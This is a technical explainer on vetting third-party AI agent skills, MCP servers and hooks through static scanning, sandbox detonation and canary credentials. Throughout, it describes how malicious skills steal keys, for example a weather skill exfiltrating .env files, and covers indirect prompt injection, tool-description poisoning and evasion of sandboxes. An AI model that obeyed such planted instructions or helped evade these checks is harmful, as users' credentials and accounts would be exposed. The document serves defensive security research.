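# Testing untrusted agent configurations in a sandbox: canary credentials, isolated execution, and what running a configuration shows that scanning it cannot

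## Agent configurations and the two ways to check them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools that open files, run commands or fetch web pages. The model uses each result to choose the next step. The agent framework, which is the software around the model, supplies the tools and sets their permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two frameworks for programming. An agent configuration is any file or package that changes an agent's information, tools or instructions, and users can extend an agent with configurations that other people have written.

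Strangers publish agent configurations on public marketplaces and in code repositories, and some do so to steal. Users can check a configuration in two ways before relying on it. A static scan inspects the files without running them. Dynamic analysis runs the configuration, usually in a sandbox, and judges it by what happens. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach. Security researchers call deliberately running a suspect item "detonation".

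### What a configuration contains

A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts, which an agent loads to gain an ability. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines an open format, shared by several frameworks, in which the instruction file opens with a name and a short description, followed by free text. Agents load a skill in stages. At the start of a session, the model receives only the names and descriptions of the available skills, roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole instruction file, and it opens the scripts and reference documents only when it needs them. The agent may therefore read a particular line in a reference document in some sessions but not others.

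Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a feature that Claude Code adds to this format. A line in SKILL.md can hold a shell command, and the framework runs the command and replaces the line with its output before the model sees the text, so the model cannot refuse the command.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and software. The server gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) gives the example of a weather lookup with a one-line description and a single input, the city name or zip code. The standard recommends that a human be able to deny any call, but the model chooses the tool. Kanellopoulos explains in *Tool Metadata Poisoning* that the model uses the description to decide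 which tool to call and what to pass to it. Whoever writes the description therefore has some influence over both. A server can also change its list of tools mid-session, so the descriptions a user read at installation may not be the ones in use a week later.

Instruction files give standing directions to any agent that works in a particular project. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, by its maintainers' count. A typical file lists build steps, test commands and style rules, and agents try to run the listed tests before they finish a task. A programmer who downloads a stranger's repository and starts an agent inside it has accepted the stranger's directions without installing anything.

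Hooks are actions, often shell commands, that the framework triggers at fixed points, such as when a session begins or before each tool call. The model does not choose whether they run. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, command hooks have the user's full permissions and can alter or delete any file that the user's account can reach. Hooks can be defined in a project's settings file, a plugin or the header of a skill, so a user who downloads any of these may also download hooks. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from settings files until the user confirms that they trust the folder. In a scripted session, it runs them without asking for confirmation.

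Project settings can also contain permission rules, which Anthropic lets teams store and share alongside their code. Google's *Trusted Folders* explains that Gemini CLI, Google's agent framework, ignores a project's settings in any folder the user has not marked as trusted, because those settings could load custom tools.

### How this differs from installing software

The documentation in an agent configuration can direct what the agent does, whereas in ordinary software it only describes what the code does. A sentence in SKILL.md asking the agent to read a certain file before answering functions as a command, although it contains no code for a conventional antivirus program to examine. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious skills on two public registries, distinguishes code-level attacks in the bundled scripts from instruction-level attacks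 in the wording.

The agent decides how to carry out an instruction, so the same sentence can lead to different commands with a different model, a different task or a second attempt. A model may refuse a suspicious step, skip it as irrelevant, or write its own script to complete it. Neither the author of a malicious skill nor a person reading it can be certain of the result.

An agent acts with the user's files, keys and permissions. A malicious skill therefore starts with the access that attackers of conventional software often have to exploit a flaw to get, and Liu and colleagues point out that this removes the exploitation stage. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, adds that such a skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. Permiso's *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem* compares agents with browser extensions, which typically get permission for specific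 websites and run with some isolation, whereas an agent may hold credentials for email, internal chat, file storage and calendars at once. Permiso sells identity security and has an interest in the comparison, but it is fair for any agent that a user has connected to that many services.

Frameworks limit what agents can do. Claude Code can prompt the user for approval before it acts, or pass proposed actions to a second model that blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and it can confine shell commands to a sandbox. These measures reduce the risk, but Anthropic acknowledges that a command run outside the sandbox with the user's approval can still write anywhere the user's account can.

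Removing a configuration may not undo its effects. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. The skill's installer writes reminders into the instruction files that OpenClaw loads in every session. Deleting the skill's folder may leave the reminders in place, where they continue to affect the agent's behaviour. The skill's author presented it as a harmless demonstration, but the same method could plant an instruction to run all commands without asking.

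A stranger's text can also reach the model without any installation. Prompt injection means inserting text that overrides or manipulates a model's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, which Liu and colleagues trace to work by Greshake and colleagues, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read during its work, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains that this works because models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with a malicious calendar entry, an MCP server that gave the agent access to the calendar, and a separate tool for executing code. Both tools worked as intended, and the danger came from having them in the same session. This makes a configuration harder to check, because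 a skill with no hostile content of its own can still send the agent to a page that has some.

### A weather skill that steals credentials

In an invented example, a stranger publishes a skill that reports the weather. Its description recommends it for any question about forecasts. The instruction file correctly explains how to query a public weather service, but an earlier setup step has the agent run a bundled script once. The script copies the contents of the file where the user keeps access keys for other services, sends them to an address the attacker controls, and ends without an error message. The agent then fetches an accurate forecast, so the user has no reason to look further.

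Real skills come close to this. On ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace that was also the site of the much larger ClawHavoc campaign, VirusTotal found a "Weather Data Fetcher" that retrieved weather data from a genuine service. It also attached the contents of the user's .env file, a common place to store keys, to a message to an outside address. Permiso reports a second weather skill that behaved in much the same way and had been installed several times before it was removed. The skill VirusTotal examined steals data during the weather request, while the invented skill does so in a setup step.

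### Static scans

Checking falls largely to users and outside researchers. Neither registry that Liu and colleagues studied vets the skills it lists, and Anthropic does not audit the security of MCP servers. Most available tools are static scanners, which use three methods, often in combination.

Pattern rules search the files for suspicious text. Liu and colleagues defined 14 patterns, including code that collects access keys, requests that send data to external domains, commands that download a script and immediately run it, and passages encoded to hide their content. These rules are fast and give the same answer every time. In the weather skill, a rule could match the location of the credentials file or the outgoing request. But many legitimate skills also read a key and contact a server to log in to an online service.

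Code analysis looks at a script's structure as well as its wording. The scanner breaks the script into its grammatical parts and looks for dangerous operations, such as launching another program or executing text as code. It may also use taint tracking, which follows data from a sensitive source to the point where it leaves the program. NVIDIA's open-source scanner *SkillSpector* has a specific finding for credentials that flow to a network request. For the weather skill, this is stronger evidence than two separate pattern matches because it connects the file the script reads with the message it sends. The method needs code, so if the skill's author had written the theft as a plain English request to the agent, there would be no variables to follow.

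A language model can examine instructions written in English. Liu and colleagues used one built on GPT-5.2 for the instruction files because malicious directions vary too much in phrasing for fixed rules. SkillSpector offers a similar stage as an option. According to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, this stage is meant to compare what a skill claims to do with what its code appears to do. A weather-report skill that requires the user's access keys would be an obvious mismatch. Unlike the other methods, a language model is vulnerable to instructions aimed at it in the text it examines. Help Net Security's *SkillSpector* notes that the tool's prompt includes protections against this.

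SkillSpector checks for 64 patterns and combines its findings into a score from 0 to 100. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, and executable scripts multiply the total by 1.3. A skill with a script and two high findings therefore scores 2 × 25 × 1.3 = 65, and SkillSpector advises against installing any skill that scores above 50. The score adds up grounds for suspicion and is not a probability that the skill's author meant harm. According to NVIDIA, the scanner cannot analyse compiled code, encrypted code or text inside images, may miss patterns in languages other than English, and does not execute anything.

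### Dynamic analysis

Running suspect material to observe what it does is a practice that comes from malware research. Antivirus programs long relied on signatures, which are byte sequences typical of known malware, so malware writers compressed or encrypted their programs to make the bytes differ in each copy. These programs still had to unpack themselves before they could do anything, so analysts ran suspect files on isolated machines and recorded their behaviour. In the mid-2000s, research systems such as TTAnalyze and CWSandbox automated this procedure for Windows programs, and Cuckoo Sandbox, begun in 2010, made it available as free software. Malware writers responded with programs that avoid malicious behaviour when they detect a sandbox.

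Liu and colleagues applied the method to skills. They ran each suspicious skill in a container, a lightweight form of isolation, and recorded its network traffic, file use and system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. They put fake keys, or canary credentials, in the containers; if these appeared in outgoing traffic, that would point to theft. They ran each skill three to five times with varying inputs, for at most 60 seconds each time. In such a setup, the records would show the weather skill's script opening the credentials file, connecting to an address unrelated to the weather, and sending the fake keys there.

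Skills are harder to test than older malware because the instructions in SKILL.md do nothing until a model reads them, whereas a Windows program starts when somebody opens it. A sandbox that holds only a skill's bundled scripts can test those scripts, but testing the instructions requires a working agent, with a model and a task that gives it a reason to load the skill.

### Measuring the errors of a check

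Three figures describe how well either kind of check performs. Recall is the share of malicious items the check catches. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Suppose somebody runs a scanner with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent on two collections, each with 20 malicious skills.

| | 1,000 skills | 10,000 skills |
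|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 20 | 20 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Benign skills | 980 | 9,980 |
| Benign skills flagged | 49 | 499 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 18 of 67, or 27% | 18 of 517, or 3.5% |

The scanner is equally good in both columns, but its precision falls from 27 to 3.5 per cent because malicious skills are rarer in the larger collection. A reviewer there would have to check about 29 flagged skills for each malicious one, and the scanner would still miss two malicious skills. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the tested skills were malicious. NVIDIA, for instance, puts SkillSpector's precision at about 87 per cent with the language-model stage switched on, but does not give that proportion. The same scanner could do much worse on a marketplace where nearly all skills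 are benign.

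## What reading a configuration and running it can each establish in principle

Better tools can improve a check's recall and its false-positive rate, but no tool can avoid both misses and false positives for every possible configuration. This limit applies both to reading a configuration and to running it, though each can reveal things that the other misses.

### Why no check can be perfect

The proof comes from early research on computer viruses. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. He then showed that identifying viruses is undecidable, which means that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. The argument runs as follows:

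1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly reports whether the program is a virus.
2. An attacker writes a program, V, that begins by running D on V itself.
3. If D reports that V is a virus, V does nothing further. If D reports that V is not a virus, V infects other programs.
4. A report of "virus" is therefore wrong, because V infects nothing. A report of "not a virus" is also wrong, because V goes on to infect other programs.
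5. D is wrong about V in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Keeping the detector secret would make V harder to write, but the proof requires only that such a program could exist. The argument also applies to harms other than infection. If V sends the user's keys to a stranger instead, the same steps show that no perfect detector of theft can exist. The result covers agent configurations because they can include scripts, and a script can be any program. It also covers configurations written entirely in English, since an agent that can run commands can write and run whatever program the text describes.

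Cohen argued that observing a program's behaviour does not avoid the undecidability of detecting a virus by its appearance. A virus opens and changes files through the same system services as legitimate software, so a monitor has to tell legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether a given use of the compiler spreads anything depends on the input, and judging the input in advance means detecting a virus by its appearance. This argument rests on a single example and is looser than Cohen's undecidability proof, but agents raise the same difficulty. An agent that sends a key to a server may be logging in or stealing the key, and the log entries may look the same.

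The proof rules out only a detector that always gives an answer and is never wrong, so useful detectors remain possible. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses in order to catch many viruses. He noted that a scheme can be designed to catch a particular virus, though another virus can be designed to evade that scheme. He considered only isolation, with no sharing of programs, to be provably safe, but thought it unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) concludes that researchers should redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

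### The limits of static analysis

Cohen's contradictory virus was a theoretical example, but attackers can also make ordinary malware very hard to analyse without running it, as Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*. They wrote a tool that transforms a program so that determining certain values exactly from the code alone is NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

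Moser and colleagues used their tool to transform three computer worms that four commercial virus scanners and a more advanced research detector had all identified. The research detector, which searched for sequences of malicious actions instead of fixed byte patterns, missed all three transformed worms. Two of the commercial scanners also missed all three, but the other two each detected two of them. The paper's conclusion that virus scanners could not identify the transformed programs is therefore too strong. However, the scanners that still worked relied at least partly on patterns in the worms' data, which the researchers considered easy to change.

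This limit is weaker than undecidability, because a computer with enough time can solve any instance of the problem. In practice, a scanner checking thousands of files does not have that time. Moser and colleagues concluded that static analysis needs dynamic analysis to complement it, since most disguises stop working once the program runs.

A scanner could also treat disguise itself as suspicious. Moser and colleagues objected that companies disguise legitimate programs to protect their intellectual property. The approach may suit skills better, since most of a skill is normally readable text. But *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusing skills with unreadable files in places that scanners skip would also block legitimate skills.

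Some harmful skills are hard to identify even though nothing in them is disguised. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a static scanner that uses no language model and tested it on 266 malicious skills, most of which they made by inserting attacks into real ones. The scanner flagged 93 per cent of the skills that steal data through code. It flagged none of the 11 that destroy files on the user's computer, 5 of the 12 that manipulate the agent in plain English, and 1 of the 3 that split the attack between modules. These last three categories are small, so their detection rates could change considerably with more samples. The scanner missed the file-destroying skills because a command that deletes a project folder looks the same in a malicious skill as in a legitimate clean-up script.

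Running the skill would show that the folder had disappeared. The tester would still have to decide whether a user who asked for that task would have wanted the folder removed.

### What a theft or a clean run proves

If a skill sends a secret to a stranger's server during a test, that single run establishes that the behaviour exists. A run without a theft shows only that none occurred on that occasion, with that model, task and environment. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes a system for testing skills, acknowledges that one attempt in a sandbox does not cover all of a skill's behaviour and that an absence of malicious actions does not mean the skill is benign. In that system, an agent decides which of the permitted actions to attempt, so the evidence depends partly on the agent's choices.

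A run in which nothing harmful happens can mean that the agent blocked or refused the attack, or that the attack never started. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these outcomes in its tests of agents on 141 tasks with third-party skills, 91 of them malicious. A refusal is useful evidence about the skill, because the transcript shows what the agent refused to do, and a different model might have done it. If the attack never started, the tester learns very little. A test can also fail for technical reasons, so Zhuang and colleagues check each task's files and dependencies to avoid mistaking a broken setup for a successful defence. In a sandbox experiment by Chen and colleagues, 30 of the 266 runs with one model failed because the sandbox had no network access.

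A scan may flag code that a script never calls, or miss a theft that no rule describes. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that static analysis often overestimates what a program can do, while dynamic analysis underestimates it by covering only the runs that took place. If an analysis includes everything a script could do, and none of it opens a network connection, then the script cannot send anything out. For a short, simple script, reading can thus prove that a behaviour is absent, which no number of clean runs can do. The proof covers only the script, since the agent may still send the script's output somewhere by other means.

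### What only a run can show

Some of what determines a configuration's effect is missing from its files, or depends on how they work together:

- An instruction file may send the agent to a web page for further directions. The file contains the address but not the page, and the page's owner can change the text at any time. A run records what the page contained on that occasion.
- New instructions can come into being while the agent works. A script may write a file or print a message that the agent then treats as guidance. Zhuang and colleagues include both among the ways in which a skill can influence an agent.
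- The destination of data may be a variable that gets its value only when the script runs. A sandbox can record the actual connection. According to *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), Permiso's commercial sandbox SandyClaw logs domain lookups and network requests, and decrypts traffic to look for stolen data.
- An attack may need several files together. An instruction that looks harmless can lead the agent to a script, whose output then completes the attack. A scanner that judges each file separately may find nothing wrong with any of them, whereas in a run the agent combines them as it would for a user.
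- The agent chooses what to do with an instruction. Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills in a sandbox with canary credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked a canary in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The two models did not receive the same set of skills, so this is only a rough comparison, but no scan of the files could have predicted either figure.

Even during a run, a monitor can lose track of data. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008) warn in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* that taint tracking is quite robust on benign software but runs into difficulties with software that may be hostile. A sandbox may also have no unusual file access or connection to record if a skill only slants the agent's advice.

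### What only reading can show

A run follows one path through a configuration, but a scanner can inspect every file, including a reference document that the agent opens once in a hundred sessions. Reading can therefore reveal branches that no test has reached.

A dormant trigger, which keeps harmful behaviour inactive until some condition is met, is the clearest case of something that reading can reveal and running can miss. One of Cohen's example viruses checks the date and makes the computer unusable once the year is later than 1984. Before then, no test on a computer with the correct date would have shown the damage. Anyone who read the program could have found the condition in a single line, unless the author had disguised it.

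Reading a configuration also takes much less time and computation than running it. Chen and colleagues' scanner processed 142 skills a second, fast enough to scan a collection of 138,133 in about 16 minutes. Ji and colleagues report that SkillDetonate, their sandbox system, took an average of 153 seconds and about 14,100 tokens per skill. At that rate, testing the same collection one skill at a time would take about 245 days. More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. The difference is somewhat exaggerated, because Chen and colleagues scanned only the collection's instruction files and used no language model. Cisco's scanner, which can use one, took 21 seconds per skill in Ji and colleagues' tests.

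Reading also carries far less risk, because it does not execute the attacker's code. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues recommend scanning everything first and reserving the more expensive methods for suspicious skills, and Ji and colleagues also see scanning as a cheap first filter. This saves money, but a malicious skill that passes the scan never reaches the sandbox. Chen and colleagues' scanner had a recall of 62 per cent on their test set. If it decided which of those skills to run, the combined system could catch at most 62 per cent of the malicious ones, however good the sandbox was.

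### How much repeated runs help

An agent may follow a malicious instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, so testers often run a configuration several times. To model how much this helps, let p be the probability that the malicious behaviour occurs in a single run.

The value of p depends on the configuration, the model, the framework and the environment, so it may differ between a sandbox and a user's computer. Zhuang and colleagues stress that two people using the same model and framework can face different risks because they have different permissions, credentials, instruction files and other installed skills. Making files read-only may stop an attack that deletes them, and network access may allow an instruction to send data to result in theft.

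The probability that a single run is clean is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, and the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a behaviour has probability p = 0.05 of appearing in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in three runs is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. With five runs the chance is 23 per cent, and it takes 59 runs to reach 95 per cent.

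| Probability per run (p) | Seen within 3 runs | Seen within 5 runs | Seen within 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 88% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 49% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 23% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 5% | 45% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A handful of runs is enough to catch behaviour that occurs about half the time, but will probably miss anything much rarer. The formula also shows that a few clean runs rule out little. If p were 0.45, five runs would all be clean about 5 per cent of the time, so by the usual 95 per cent standard, five clean runs exclude only values of p above roughly 0.45. Attackers can benefit even from a low p if a skill is widely used. If users run it in 1,000 sessions and p is 0.05 in each, the expected number of thefts is 50.

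The calculation assumes that the monitor recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. It also assumes that runs are independent, which may not be true if they repeat the same task. Suppose a malicious instruction has a 10 per cent chance of taking effect in half of all tasks and no chance in the other half, so the average is still 5 per cent. A tester who picks a new task at random for each of 59 runs has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. Repeating one randomly chosen task 59 times reduces that chance to about 50 per cent, because half the time the instruction cannot take effect in the chosen task.

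The bottom row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the behaviour depends on a condition that cannot occur in the sandbox. Then p is 0, and every run is clean however many times the test is repeated. The condition might be a later date, an account that the sandbox lacks, a second session with the same user, or a delay longer than the test. Some of the suspicious skills that Liu and colleagues ran for at most 60 seconds each had such a delay. The same condition may be met every day on the user's computer. To detect such behaviour, the tester has to change the conditions of the run.

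### Behaviour that changes under test

A configuration may behave differently under test. The difference may be accidental, as when a skill needs an online service that the sandbox lacks, or deliberate, as it has long been in conventional malware. Ji and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for skills, because a skill's text can also influence the agent running the test. They add that no sandbox is guaranteed to expose every behaviour that depends on a hidden condition, and they describe their proposals as ways to reduce the problem.

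One approach, forced execution, comes from the analysis of conventional programs. At a branch, a program tests a condition and continues in one of two directions. Peng and colleagues' X-Force overrides the outcome at a small number of branches, then repeats the run with different choices. It supplies random values where the program expects input and provides extra memory when a forced path would otherwise crash.

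The researchers tested X-Force on ten real malware samples. One received its commands from a remote server that had since gone offline. In about five hours and 800 runs, X-Force exposed several functions that an earlier analysis had not reported, including one that deletes every file on the hard disk. Another sample stole passwords saved in web browsers, but first checked whether any were saved. An automated sandbox had recorded nothing that looked malicious, whereas X-Force revealed the theft after exploring 30 paths.

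Peng and colleagues acknowledge that X-Force cannot explore every path and may follow some that no real input could produce. Its findings are therefore weaker evidence than a theft observed in an ordinary run. They show that the program contains harmful code and what that code does, but not that the conditions for running it could ever occur.

Instructions in SKILL.md are text, so a sandbox can't force an agent to follow them by overriding a branch in machine code. Most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed contained instructions that the agent read but did not follow. Ji and colleagues suggest training a "force-execution agent" that would reliably follow every branch in the text. Testing with such an agent would show more of what a skill asks for, but less of what a user's own agent would do. It could also raise false alarms, for example if the agent carried out a deletion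 that a legitimate skill reserves for users who request it.

Ji and colleagues also propose more realistic and varied environments, with simulated versions of the outside services that skills expect. They want the field to develop a standard environment, as malware researchers came to share sandboxes such as Cuckoo. A simulated service can raise p above 0 when the missing service was the only obstacle. It helps only with conditions the tester has anticipated, and it cannot reproduce unknown instructions that an attacker's real server would have sent.

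They also suggest repeating the runs with differently worded prompts. A skill that is harmless when the user asks for a summary may be harmful when the user asks for a software update, so varied prompts can catch behavior that repeating a single task would miss. But they won't trigger behavior that depends on an account the sandbox lacks or a date that hasn't arrived. Reading the files first can reveal these conditions. If a script checks for a particular account, for example, the tester can add a fake one and run the skill again.

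## Canary credentials and what a triggered one proves

Canary credentials, also called honeytokens, work as an alarm because nobody has a legitimate reason to send them to a stranger. The fake keys that Liu and colleagues put in their containers are an example.

### Origins of the idea

Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word "honeytoken" in February 2003 on a mailing list about intrusion detection. Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, passed the idea on to a list about honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers. That July, in a paper for Symantec (2003), he defined a honeytoken as a honeypot that is not a computer. It can be any record, file or login that nobody is authorised to use. A hospital might add a medical record for a non-existent patient, John F. Kennedy, and investigate any employee who opens it. Spitzner considered only the name new, since he had read of mapmakers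 who added invented roads to catch copyists.

His paper already describes both mechanisms that matter for testing agent configurations. In one example, an email to a finance director includes a login for a decoy server, and the server's owner learns of any attempt to use it. The login is a live canary, which works just well enough to raise an alarm. In another, a fake credit card number sits in a database while a monitor searches network traffic for its digits. The number is an inert canary, which does nothing itself but is easy to find.

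A canary credential is bait, so it has to look worth stealing. In AI, "canary" can also mean a string that labels a text so that its owner can tell where the text went. Benchmark creators put a unique string in their test files so that developers can keep those files out of training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on them. Developers also hide a random string in a system prompt, the standing text an application gives its model, and check whether the string appears in replies.

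### Live canaries

Thinkst, a security company, runs a free service called Canarytokens. Among other things, it issues keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. Bourke and Grzelak (2018) recommend AWS keys as honeytokens because attackers find them so interesting. Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) explains how they work:

1. The defender requests a key and supplies an email address and a note of where the key will go.
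2. The service creates a user with no permissions in Thinkst's own AWS account and generates a key for that user.
3. The defender leaves the key where an attacker would look.
4. Somebody tries the key, and AWS logs the call.
5. A filter picks the entry out of the log and passes it to Thinkst's server, which emails the defender the note, the caller's IP address and details of the caller's software.

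The canary key is genuine, so an attacker normally has to try it to learn that it is worthless. Attackers can recognise some canaries without using them, however. Grafana Labs describes an attacker who stole secrets that included canary AWS keys. The attacker checked the secrets with TruffleHog, a program that finds and tests leaked keys, and its query to AWS set off the alarm.

An address can also serve as a canary. Bourke and Grzelak suggest putting links to a private subdomain in internal documents and raising an alarm whenever a computer looks up that subdomain.

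### Inert canaries

An inert canary needs no outside service. The tester generates a random string in the format of a key, writes it into a file in the sandbox and records which file holds which string. The tester then runs the configuration, logs everything it tries to send, and searches the log for the string. A match shows which secret was in the outgoing data, which message contained it and where that message was addressed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues used nonfunctional canaries of this general kind, with synthetic files in disposable environments, when they checked suspicious skills for *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026).

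Most web traffic is encrypted, so the sandbox must either decrypt it, as SandyClaw does, or record the data before encryption. Blocking the network can also hide evidence, because if a firewall refuses the connection, the script never sends the body of its message and the network record contains only the destination. A tester can avoid this by using a fake server that accepts the connection. mcpvet (2026), a small open-source tool for testing MCP servers, blocks outgoing traffic but monitors the server's JavaScript calls. Its documentation warns that compiled code can evade this monitoring.

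A search for planted credentials can cover more than network traffic. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents 406 attack tasks for OpenClaw and two related frameworks. In the credential-theft tasks, a program searches nine output channels for planted strings, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory files and the framework's log. The agent's commands go to simulated Google office services, which record them, so no message reaches a real account.

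### How the two mechanisms compare

An inert canary can produce a match as soon as the sandbox records a message containing it. A live AWS key is slower because Amazon's logging adds a delay, which Thinkst's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken* puts at 2 to 30 minutes. The alert may come much later if the thief stores the key for weeks before trying it.

A live canary also works only if the stolen credential can reach the thief and the thief can then reach AWS, so the tester has to let the stolen data leave the sandbox. An inert canary works in a sandbox with no outside connection, as long as something in the sandbox accepts or records the message carrying it.

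A live canary raises no alarm if the thief never uses it. Thinkst claims on its help page that nobody can use one of its AWS keys without triggering an alert, but its 2017 description says that Amazon logs important calls but not all calls. Canaries that contact a server when someone opens a document also fail if the reader is offline or if a service strips out active content, as *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out.

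An inert canary can go undetected if the thief changes the string. For example, Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text, turns the characters K7Q2 into SzdRMg==, so a search for the original finds nothing. The tester can search for encoded versions too, but Base64 works on groups of three bytes, so the result depends on where in the file the secret begins, and each secret needs three patterns. Splitting the string across two messages hides it from a search of single messages, and encrypting it with a key unknown to the tester hides it from any list of patterns. Taint tracking can sometimes follow the data through such changes. A live canary does not have this problem, because the thief has to restore the original credential before using it.

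An inert canary is usually better for a test before installation because it produces a result during the run and needs no real connection to the attacker. A tester can also combine the two mechanisms, since a program can search the traffic for a live AWS key just as it would for an inert one.

### From reading a secret to using it

A stolen secret may be read from a file, placed in the model's context, sent out of the sandbox and used by somebody. Each of these steps has different possible innocent explanations. A theft may not involve all four, since a script can send a key without the model ever seeing it.

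Reading a canary credential is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. A legitimate tool has to read its own key, and Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* explains that OpenClaw keeps every key in one plain-text file that all skills read. A skill that needs one key therefore opens the file that holds the rest. Backup programs and security tools also open credential files for legitimate reasons. When Liu and colleagues reviewed skills that had set off an alarm in their sandbox, most of those they could not confirm as malicious were benign tools, such as credential managers. The agent may also open a credential file on its own while looking for a way to complete the task.

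A secret enters the model's context, the text the model works from, when the agent opens a file containing it or runs a script that prints it. Frameworks pass a script's printed output to the model, so a debugging statement can expose a key. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) attributes 73.5 per cent of the credential leaks it found in skills to debug logging. This exposure is dangerous because an attacker could later use prompt injection to get the key from the model, but it usually suggests carelessness rather than theft.

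A scan alone often misjudges whether a skill prints a credential. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports a check of 433 skills that a scanner had flagged because they seemed to print one. Only 22 printed a real secret. The others printed things like a server name, a file path or a masked preview. A canary settles the question for any script that runs, because the output can be searched for the canary's exact value.

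If the model runs on a provider's servers, everything in its context leaves the computer. A tester who counted this traffic would record a theft whenever a secret entered the context. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills, avoids this problem by excluding traffic to the agent's own model provider, but it would then miss a script that sent stolen data to an attacker's account with the same provider.

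Sending a secret anywhere else is much stronger evidence, though the destination matters. A weather skill that sends its weather key to the weather service is logging in. If it sends an AWS key there, something is wrong, but the cause may be a crash report that includes every environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to programs). The framework can also be at fault. Niu and colleagues found that SeClaw, a hardened relative of OpenClaw, made some leaks more likely because its notification tool required a message, and models filled that field with the actual credential. To blame the configuration, the tester has to show that the secret went to an address unrelated to the task and that the configuration caused the leak.

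If somebody uses a canary credential from outside the sandbox, the tester knows that it escaped. Thinkst's *A "Safety Net" for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) explains that an alert includes the caller's IP address and the AWS function called. These details can rule out some false alarms. For example, a skill for managing cloud servers might legitimately call AWS with the key it finds, but that call would come from the sandbox's address. A call from elsewhere could still come from an automated service that searches for leaked keys and tests them. Even a confirmed theft does not show who wrote the malicious code, or whether the skill's publisher knew about it.

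### Where to plant canaries

Thieves look in standard places, so canaries belong in the AWS credentials file, SSH private key files (used to log in to other computers), .env files and environment variables. They also belong in the framework's own files. According to Auth0, the ClawHavoc campaign targeted the .env file in OpenClaw's settings folder. Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* says the two parts of an AWS key must stay together because a thief needs both to use it.

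Decoys should also fit the configuration's stated purpose. A weather skill that finds no weather key may stop with an error before it reaches the malicious step, so the tester needs to supply a key. The real weather service would reject a fake one, so the tester must simulate the service or open a disposable account. The sandbox also needs secrets that the skill has no reason to touch, such as an AWS key and a database password, because their movement reveals a theft. Each secret needs a different value so that the tester can tell which one the skill took.

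A canary credential's surroundings have to be plausible too. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on decoys in company networks, notes that real credentials are closely tied to their organisation, and that decoys made from a template lack this detail. A home folder containing only keys would look odd to an attacker's script, and perhaps to the agent.

Using fresh values for each run lets the tester trace a theft to a particular run. If ten skills run with the same AWS key and somebody uses it a week later, any of the ten could be responsible. Spitzner proposed putting a different fake login in each executive's email for the same reason. *InferD* (2026), a decoy AI server, records which planted credential a visitor presents. Fresh values also prevent false matches caused by leftovers from an earlier run, such as a value in the agent's memory file, and stop attackers from compiling a list of known canaries.

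On a working computer, the number of canaries affects the chance of catching a thief. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) considers an attacker who picks one credential at random from m real ones and k canaries that look the same. If β is the chance that the alarm fails, the probability of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

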